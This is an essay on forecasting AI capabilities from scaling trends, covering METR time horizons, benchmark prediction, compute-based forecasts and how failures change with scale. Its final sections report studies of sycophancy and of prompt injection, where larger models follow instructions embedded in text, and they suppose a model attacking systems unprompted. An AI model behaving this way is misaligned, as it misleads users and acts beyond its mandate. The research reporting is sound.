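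Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though the answers are short. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied twelve such tests with five families of models and found that the difficulty comes from the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct choice a probability of 0.40 gets the question right if the three wrong choices have 0.20 each, but gets it wrong if one of them has 0.45. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong choices will change with scale, as well as the probability of the right one.

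Pretraining loss doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Each step in turning that probability into a final score weakens the score's relationship with scale. The researchers studied how the probabilities of right and wrong choices change together as compute increases, and they think scaling laws for wrong choices might be achievable.

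### OpenAI's forecast of coding scores

OpenAI's GPT-4 report includes forecasts of both loss and a specific ability. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The report charts only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was accurate. OpenAI says the other five predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

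A thousandfold extrapolation of a useful skill is impressive, and it shows that specific abilities can sometimes be predicted. But the method works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, since otherwise they have no pass rate to extrapolate. It therefore can't predict abilities that small models lack entirely, which are the ones where a warning would be most valuable.

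The same report describes a trend that reversed. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse, apparently because the outcome increasingly influenced their answers. GPT-4 got every question right, whereas extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a poor result.

### How often the trends hold

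Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to count how many tasks have a trend worth extrapolating. ("Downstream" performance is how well a model does on tasks people care about, as opposed to its loss.) They took an earlier study's results on 46 tasks and checked whether each score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 did, or 39%. On some of the other 28, models got worse as their loss improved, or got better and then worse. On the rest, scores jumped, were too noisy to extrapolate, or had no visible trend.

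Small differences in method could also change a trend's shape. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, showed a clean trend in one study but an up-and-down trend in another that offered fewer answer choices. For one question-answering task, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. The BoolQ result suggests that 39% may be too pessimistic for someone with a wider range of models, and Lourie, Hu and Cho think better methods might overcome some of these difficulties.

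The link between loss and ability is much tighter among models trained on the same text. In their later work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that such models have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens. If this extends to designs very unlike the transformer, switching to one wouldn't by itself change how pretraining loss relates to ability. But the finding doesn't let us predict what models could do at a loss that none has reached yet.

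Another response to irregular curves is to train a model to predict them instead of choosing a formula by hand. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 pretraining runs, each scored on 66 tasks. Using a new model's results from the first 20% of training, the network predicts that model's accuracy for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which fit an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy separately for each task. The logistic laws did worse even though the researchers gave them the model's true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from learning how accuracy tends to change during training, and the rest from using the losses on individual tokens instead of their average.

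These tasks don't leave much room for large errors, so an error of 2 to 4 points is less impressive than it sounds. On the MMLU tasks, always guessing the average score from the training data would give an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic laws and 2.0 for the neural network. The network's predictions also identified the better of two training runs 77% of the time, against 64% for the logistic laws and 50% for chance. That is useful to a developer deciding which run to continue, although the choice would still be wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

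The simple formulas' errors were about four times as large on other model families, including one that mixes transformer layers with recurrent ones, as on new runs of familiar models. The neural network did much better, so forecasting is still possible for unfamiliar kinds of model. However, the network was given the first fifth of each run and had to extrapolate only about fivefold. Forecasting what a new design will do before anyone has trained it is much harder. Hu and colleagues also tested only classification tasks, in which a model picks an answer instead of writing one.

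Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied written answers to 128 primary-school maths problems and 128 competition problems. They used the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tried to predict the results of the largest from those trained with less compute. They measured the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds and, like OpenAI, fitted a curve to its negative logarithm. On the primary-school problems, forecasts from compute were reliable only if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts per problem, the limit was nearer a factor of 30. When the fit included only smaller models, the curve itself was unstable.

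They also tried predicting from the probability that each model assigned to a correct written solution. The resulting curve hardly changed even when they fitted it only to models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But its forecasts of the largest model were about as accurate as the others, so the extra stability hasn't yet made predictions much better.

Their fit also shows how much a forecast can depend on the training recipe. For a single attempt at the primary-school problems, the curve has a floor of roughly 2, which corresponds to a success rate of about 14% even with unlimited compute. OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark. So the 14% limit applied to models trained the way Pythia was, and treating it as a limit on language models in general would have produced a forecast that was far too low.

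### The gap between what a test shows and what a model can do

A model's test score depends partly on how people train and prompt it after pretraining. For example, Wei and colleagues report that prompting models to write out their reasoning beat ordinary prompting on maths problems only in models trained with at least about 10²³ FLOP. Someone who tried the technique only on small models would have concluded that it didn't work, and might then have tested large models without it and underestimated them.

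The technique can also make an ability seem to require more scale than it does. In one experiment that Wei's team describes, training models on written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 68 billion. Another group soon got smaller models with a different design to follow instructions, so the apparent threshold was partly due to the original method.

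Giving a model more attempts can reveal abilities too. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a single attempt will usually suggest that it can't. Given a hundred independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once. Whether this counts as being able to solve it depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. It often should count for maths answers or programs that can be checked automatically. RL can then make the model succeed more often.

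For these reasons, a poor score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A good score is usually better evidence that it has one, unless the model has seen the questions or similar ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* by comparing results on a 2025 maths competition with results on an older set of problems. They found no clear sign that models released after the competition had inflated scores, but couldn't rule out a modest effect.

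The main purpose of that study was to predict what a model could achieve after good post-training (all the training that follows pretraining). The researchers collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and estimated, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. That score was easier to predict than a model's score straight after pretraining. Larger pretrained models quite often scored below smaller ones, but the best results after post-training rose much more consistently with compute.

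The gap between pretrained and post-trained models depends on the skill. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, pretrained models already scored close to the best post-trained models. On hard maths problems and following instructions, pretrained models were far behind, so testing a model right after pretraining would mostly miss what it could later do in these areas.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the relationship between compute and the best scores stayed the same over time, by fitting it to one period's models and testing it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the predicted limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The limit for maths kept rising. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score on the hard maths problems went from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose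 from 15% to 52%. (These figures hold model size fixed, not compute, and newer small models may have trained on much more text.)

The four stable benchmarks are reassuring for short-term planning, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the periods were only three months long, and the researchers didn't test the curves at amounts of compute beyond the range they had fitted. Across all six benchmarks, the curves' average calibration error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. In a further test on about 2,400 models released up to March 2026, the old limits mostly held. The main exceptions were again in maths, where the predictions were too low. Developers have done much of their RL in maths, so the predictions failed where training methods were changing fastest.

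### Which forecasts to trust

Forecasts are most accurate when they predict an average over many tasks, for a model trained by the same recipe as the models already measured and with at most about 100 times their compute. Averaging helps because an early jump on one task can offset a late jump on another. The factor of 100 is a rough guide based on one family of small models, and longer extrapolations sometimes work, as OpenAI's coding forecast did. Developers planning their next model are often close to these conditions.

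Forecasts of when a particular ability will appear are much less accurate, especially if small models show no sign of it. They get worse still when they extend over several factors of ten in compute, or when developers change how they train models. People worried about AI risk often need this kind of forecast, because they want to know when a model will first be able to do a specific dangerous thing, and they can't work that out from a reliable forecast of average performance.

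This complicates Pachocki's proposal to agree on a perplexity limit in advance. Developers could probably predict when a training run would reach the limit, but they would have a much poorer idea of what a model at that limit could do.

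## What scaling tells forecasters about advanced AI

Most forecasters of advanced AI track what new models can do, rather than their loss, and estimate when models will reach an important level, such as being able to do a researcher's job. Scaling might help them in three ways. It could produce a trend that they can extend. It could test whether the current approach is enough to reach AGI, because people who doubt this expect its gains to run out. And it could show people outside the field what AI can already do. A scaling result that helps with one of these purposes may help very little with another.

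### Time horizons and the Capabilities Index

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and treats the time they need as a measure of each task's difficulty. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve of this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

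P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR also reports the task length at which P is 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when first measured. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to each project, like a freelancer or a new hire, so an employee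 who already knows the code could be much faster.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its units depend on the statistical model behind it, so a ten-point gain near the top of the scale may not be the same size of improvement as one lower down. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, a ten-point gain would mean a horizon four times as long.

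Both measures show progress becoming roughly twice as fast in 2024. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because both rely largely on tasks that a computer can mark, and developers train heavily on tasks like these.

### A worked forecast

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, in February 2025. Until then, horizons had been doubling about every 207 days. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the old rate, its horizon would have been 60 × 2^(346/207), or about 190 minutes. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would have been about 890 minutes. METR measured 719 minutes, which is much closer to the second figure.

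But nobody could have used the faster rate in February 2025, because METR fitted it in January 2026 to models released since 2024. A fairer test starts with Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured when it published that rate. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours and came out about two and a half months before Opus 4.6. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 would have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of nearly 9 hours at the 89-day rate and a little over 6 hours at the 207-day rate.

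Both predictions fall within the uncertainty of METR's measurement. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were few failures to show where its limit was. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the latest acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

Progress since early 2025 was probably faster than the old trend, but a forecaster can't tell from this measurement how much faster. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute estimate is right, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, would imply a doubling time of about 144 days, which is much shorter than the old trend's 207 days. The top of the interval would imply about 58 days.

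METR's methods also changed. In its January revision, METR (2026) used more long tasks and new testing software, which lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR remeasured existing models. In March, it corrected another mistake in its calculations.

The required success rate matters too:

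| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only 6%. Opus 4.6 has a smaller b in the formula, so its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. This could be a real difference between the models or noise from the small number of long tasks. Either way, someone deciding which jobs to give an AI without checking its work would have seen little progress in those two months.

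Minutes may not be an even scale of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. For models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023, and that of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was about 40 minutes at the end of 2024. Most of that increase was in the range where difficulty hardly changes, which may explain part of the acceleration in 2024 but can't explain the growth from 60 to 719 minutes.

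Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace human workers, because the tasks are artificial and the human times come from a small, biased sample. If the human times are too long by the same factor for tasks of every length, every horizon is too long but the doubling time is unaffected. The trend would be misleading if the error grew or shrank with task length. This is a real possibility, since METR more often estimates the human times for its longest tasks instead of measuring them.

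### Why the trend became faster

The essay *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that training compute and time horizons had both been growing three- or fourfold a year. Horizons then began growing about tenfold a year, while compute growth didn't speed up. After two years, horizons would be about ten times as long at the new rate as at the old one. Someone forecasting from compute alone would have missed this acceleration. It began at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, so it isn't simply a result of larger models.

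The effects of adopting RL and of scaling it are hard to separate, because developers were rapidly increasing RL while it still used little compute. The essay forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute.

RL could also have caused a sudden jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in RL might bring horizons to eight hours by August 2025. There was no very large jump, but horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. This is encouraging for forecasters because the new technique sped up progress gradually enough for them to notice and adjust.

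By November 2026 the expected slowdown hadn't arrived, at least at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's research and found that its models' scores on a version of ECI had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR credited about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.)

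The cause is less certain than the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The evidence for the acceleration also depends partly on models the public can't use. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from the released models alone that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the rate was otherwise unchanged, but the unreleased models make that hard to believe.

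Larger pretraining runs, RL and perhaps AI-assisted research have all contributed to trends that look fairly smooth. A forecaster who extends these trends assumes both that bigger models will be better and that developers will keep finding other ways to improve them.

### From benchmarks to real work

Even an accurate forecast of METR's measure might poorly predict what AI can do in a job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

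In 2026, OpenAI and Google released data on how their own staff use AI. From this data, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting ECI scores into METR horizons gives estimates 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The OpenAI gap would be larger if Naam had not adjusted the company's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

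A gap like this matters less if real work follows the same exponential trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so with a doubling every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmark. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October, and in that case the delay keeps getting longer.

OpenAI's results look better at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of tasks requiring two to four hours of human work in March and 46% in October. Their success at tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. But success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded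 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

The same company's data can support a fast trend or a slow one, depending on how reliable the AI needs to be. For a researcher who can easily check a result and try again, 46% may be very useful. The 80% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to let the AI work unsupervised, though even that might be too lenient.

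### The record of forecasts based on compute

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast AGI from compute in her "biological anchors" report. She estimated how much training compute AGI would need from comparisons with biology, such as the computation done by a human brain or by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then estimated the growth of "effective compute", which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it. Her forecast for when effective compute would reach the requirement centred on the 2050s. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a model that added the effect of AI helping with AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

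In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviews how these forecasts have done. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the falling price of compute, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, while John Crox's 2025 assessment, which used Epoch's data, put the growth at about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

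That error makes a big difference to the forecast date. Alexander estimates that AGI in these models takes about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3. Effective compute would take about 22 years to grow that much at 3.6 times a year, and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year. This calculation leaves out much of the models' detail, but it agrees fairly well with the result from Crox, who got AGI in 2030 when he put the newer figures into Davidson's model.

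Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, and said she had spent less time on this part than on the others. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out this weakness at the time. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values where it should have used ranges. Under the model, AGI had less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date that is now Alexander's median forecast.

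Alexander thinks the record is good news for forecasting, because correcting a couple of numbers would have produced a forecast that looks prescient today. This seems a bit generous, since AGI hasn't arrived on any agreed definition. The corrected model agrees with what many people now expect, but nobody knows whether its 2030 forecast is right. The record supports the claim that effective compute is a useful measure of progress, but it doesn't yet support the biological estimates of how much compute AGI would require.

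Davidson's forecast of takeoff is even harder to assess. In 2023 he gave about a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years, and about a 25% chance that this would take under one year. The one-year figure rose to 40% if he cut the compute AGI would need from 10³⁶ FLOP to 10³¹, measured with 2020 algorithms. He also guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of around 1.3 to 1.8. METR's findings at Anthropic look close to the top of that range, but it isn't clear whether today's models could do 20% of all cognitive tasks.

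Individual experts have recently tended to be too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). That judgment may have been premature. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, in a chart that Naam reproduces. Taken as a 50% horizon, this is above Cotra's median but within her 20th-to-80th percentile range.

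METR's report on Anthropic was a bigger surprise. Zvi notes that METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi also considers the finding several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. Naam, by contrast, finds that the scenario overestimated by more than 100 times the length of real research tasks that AI could do.

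### Whether trends carry over to a new design

All these forecasts could be wrong if AGI needs a different design. Yann LeCun expects the first AGI to use deep learning but not language models, and Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. If either is right, progress in language models might not help much in predicting when AGI will arrive.

Alexander disagreed in a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms. He argued that extrapolating from language models is the best available forecasting method even if they never become AGI, because a replacement might arrive soon enough to cause little delay and then improve at the same pace.

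The history Alexander gives in his review of Cotra's forecast supports only part of this. He finds only two sharp bends in AI's trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, when modern deep learning took off, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024, with reasoning models. The arrival of the transformer in 2017 isn't one of them. So progress continued through three changes of technique, but in two cases it sped up rather than continuing at the same rate. Reasoning models are still language models, so the 2024 change is weak evidence about a design as different as the one LeCun has in mind.

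Time-horizon charts and ECI trends are also likely to hide new designs at first, because they usually follow the best model at any given time. A new design doesn't affect the trend until it becomes the best, and by then it may be improving much faster. The LSTM and transformer curves described earlier show that two designs can improve at different rates. A trend in the best available model may therefore be a good guide to whether progress will stall but a poor guide to whether it will jump. Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who studies brain-like learners, expects sudden progress after a switch to a new design.

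Alexander's argument seems strong on whether to dismiss AGI as a distant problem, but it helps much less in estimating how long people would have to prepare after a new design started to work.

### Testing whether the current approach is enough

Scaling also tests predictions about what the current approach can do. If developers keep scaling it and it keeps gaining abilities that doubters said it would lack, the doubters should become less doubtful, by the amount Bayes' theorem gives.

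Suppose that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the current approach is enough for AGI. They choose a milestone that AI would have an 80% chance of reaching by a certain date if the approach is enough, and a 40% chance of reaching if it isn't. If AI reaches the milestone, the new probability is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

If AI misses it, the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.6, and the probability falls to 25%. A miss would therefore be stronger evidence than a success.

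The size of the update depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods. If AI had a 90% chance of reaching the milestone when the approach is enough and an 85% chance when it isn't, success would raise the probability that the approach is enough only from 50% to 51%. Many benchmarks probably provide similarly weak evidence. A person who thinks language models lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning on the job, can still expect them to do very well on short, self-contained coding problems, especially after a lot of RL on similar problems, so even a perfect score would hardly count against that view.

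Repeated successes can be misleading too. A second independent milestone with the same likelihoods as the first would raise the probability from 67% to 80%. But if both successes came from the same RL on tasks with checkable answers, the second would raise it by much less. Dozens of rising benchmark scores may provide only a few independent pieces of evidence.

A more informative test would use abilities that are hard to train directly. METR moved in this direction with its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In May, METR had warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Some capabilities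 were still improving exponentially. But models designed no new AI evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures favour the doubters a little, but less than they might seem to. People who think the current approach is enough don't claim it has already reached AGI, so they would also expect failures today. The two sides disagree about what will happen next. If judgment improves a year or two behind coding, that would be good evidence that the current approach is enough. Evidence against that view would be good if coding horizons grow from days to months while models still can't design a useful evaluation.

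Both sides would also need to agree in advance on what counts as the current approach. Otherwise, either side could make almost any outcome fit its view. For example, OpenAI's reasoning models could count as a success for scaling or as the new idea that scaling needed.

### What outsiders learn

Scaling can show people who don't build AI what models can do. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Paul Christiano, 2023) argues that researchers should publish more about what existing models can do, even if this speeds up AI development. Christiano was writing about ARC Evals, the group that became METR.

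Developers who underestimate their models may take too few precautions, for instance by spending too little on protecting them from theft or assuming that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments are also more likely to act on dangerous abilities they know about. Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI progress.

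Several of his reasons concern who learns from the information. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of their strengths, so published results mainly inform everyone else. The people most eager to scale AI were already short of chips, money and trained staff, so making more people enthusiastic would have a limited effect. Ideas such as written reasoning appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, which suggests secrecy wouldn't have delayed them for long. He also expected slower progress later to offset some of the effect of the extra investment.

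METR's own chart provides mixed evidence on this argument. By April 2026 the chart had reached Wall Street investors, and AI companies were competing for the longest horizon. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* links it to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have spent on chips and data centres. If the chart caused even a small part of that spending, the harm from acceleration could be larger than Christiano allowed for. But the companies had strong reasons to spend anyway, so it is hard to say how much the chart added.

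METR's report on Anthropic changed the views of people who follow AI closely. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi collects several forecasts that people revised after the report, all towards faster progress, and describes Christiano's call for a pause. METR's own staff had seen public results but not the internal ones, and their surprise suggests that Christiano may have underestimated how much specialists could learn.

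His ratio of 5 to 10 is too uncertain to rely on, but the argument's direction seems right to the extent that somebody acts on the information. However, it supports measuring AI and publishing the results, not scaling AI faster. Outsiders learn from scaling only about the models they are allowed to see. Anthropic's three best models were unreleased when METR studied them, and the public version of the report omits much of the evidence others would need to check its conclusions.

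### Judging risk by compute

Governments have sometimes used training compute as a substitute for measuring a model's abilities. One advantage is that developers can calculate it before training the model. The White House's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act applies a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that such thresholds are likely to fail. Neither government justified the number it chose, and researchers can't predict which abilities appear at which scale well enough to justify one. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, get worse with scale, but they occur far below the thresholds too. Better data and training can also make up for size. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which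 has 176 billion. Training compute also doesn't include the compute a model uses when it answers, which can greatly change what it can do.

Hooker's comparisons show that a regulator can't rank two models by risk from their raw training compute alone. The models compared differ in age and quality, so compute may still matter when the method stays the same. This is compatible with the partial success of Cotra's forecast, because effective compute can be a reasonable guide to how the best models improve over a decade.

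A fixed threshold also weakens over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Crox's figures suggest, then in about two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with a tenth of the compute and stay below the threshold. Hooker suggests a threshold that moves with the models released each year, along with a risk index that combines several measures of performance. That would catch more of the efficient models, but an index built from benchmarks, like METR's measure, would have trouble with abilities that are hard to test.

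## How failures and dangerous abilities change with scale

An index built from benchmarks mostly measures what a model can do (its capability). The harm a model causes also depends on how often it does harmful things that nobody wanted (its propensity) and on its access to tools, websites and other people's systems.

Suppose that in 1 run out of 1,000, a model attacks a system nobody asked it to, and that 5% of its attacks succeed. A million runs would lead to about 50 break-ins. If its successor makes such attacks in only 1 run out of 5,000 but succeeds 50% of the time, a million runs would lead to about 100 break-ins, twice as many even though the successor misbehaves a fifth as often.

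Scaling generally makes models more capable, but it could make them either more or less prone to unwanted behaviour. A larger model understands instructions better and needs fewer shortcuts to finish a task. But it is also better at finding shortcuts its developers overlooked, and at reproducing the human errors in its training text. Newer models tend to have more pretraining, more RL and wider access to tools all at once, so comparing successive releases can't show which of these changed their behaviour. Studies that change one and hold the others fixed are more informative, though most of them use fairly small models.

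### Failures that grow, and some that reverse

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They tested the entries on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Of the 99 entries, 11 won prizes, all at the lowest of three levels because none met the criteria for the higher two.

In one winning task, Memo Trap, the model has to end a famous phrase with an unusual word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". Larger models more often gave the familiar ending. Another task, Modus Tollens, asks whether arguments like this one are valid: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he doesn't have a dog; so he doesn't have a pet. Small models answered "Yes" nearly 100% of the time and large ones nearly 0%. McKenzie's team suggest that the large models had learned a mistake people often make. But the right answer to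 every question was "Yes", so a small model that always said yes would have got full marks without understanding the arguments.

Prompt Injection is more worrying for models that read web pages or email. In this task, the model has to copy text and ignore any instructions in it. Results improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP and then got worse, because models became good enough at following instructions to follow the ones they should have ignored. Training on human feedback didn't reliably help. On a task that required copying sentences without correcting their mistakes, it made performance fall faster with scale.

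Some of these trends soon reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models on the 11 tasks, the largest of which was trained with far more compute than any model in the original contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept falling on only four. When the prompt included one worked example, performance on those four also recovered or levelled off.

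A likely explanation is that each task contains an easier, distracting task. When asked whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon, a small model answers at random, a medium-sized model associates beagles with dogs and picks the wrong answer, and a larger model accounts for the "not". If so, some failures appear in medium-sized models and disappear in larger ones. But larger models often recovered only partly, and the largest version of PaLM frequently did no better than the smallest. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

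Later models still have some failures of this kind. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse. These make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48 to 68% on them, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41 to 54%. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the problems were selected for larger models doing worse on them. Using more compute at answer time can also hurt. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

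### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, was an early example of a propensity that seemed to grow with scale. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found the same in PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, on questions with no correct answer. Training on instructions made the problem worse, but a fairly small amount of extra training on artificial examples reduced it.

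Newer models show a different pattern on factual questions. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models about 42,000 questions, with and without a user's opinion. The smallest model had 1 billion parameters, and several had tens of billions or more. Larger models were less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. But when a model started with a wrong answer and the user suggested another wrong one, larger models were no better at finding the right answer. All the models remained suggestible. Telling them "we think the answer is X", where X was wrong, cut average accuracy by 29 percentage points to 28%.

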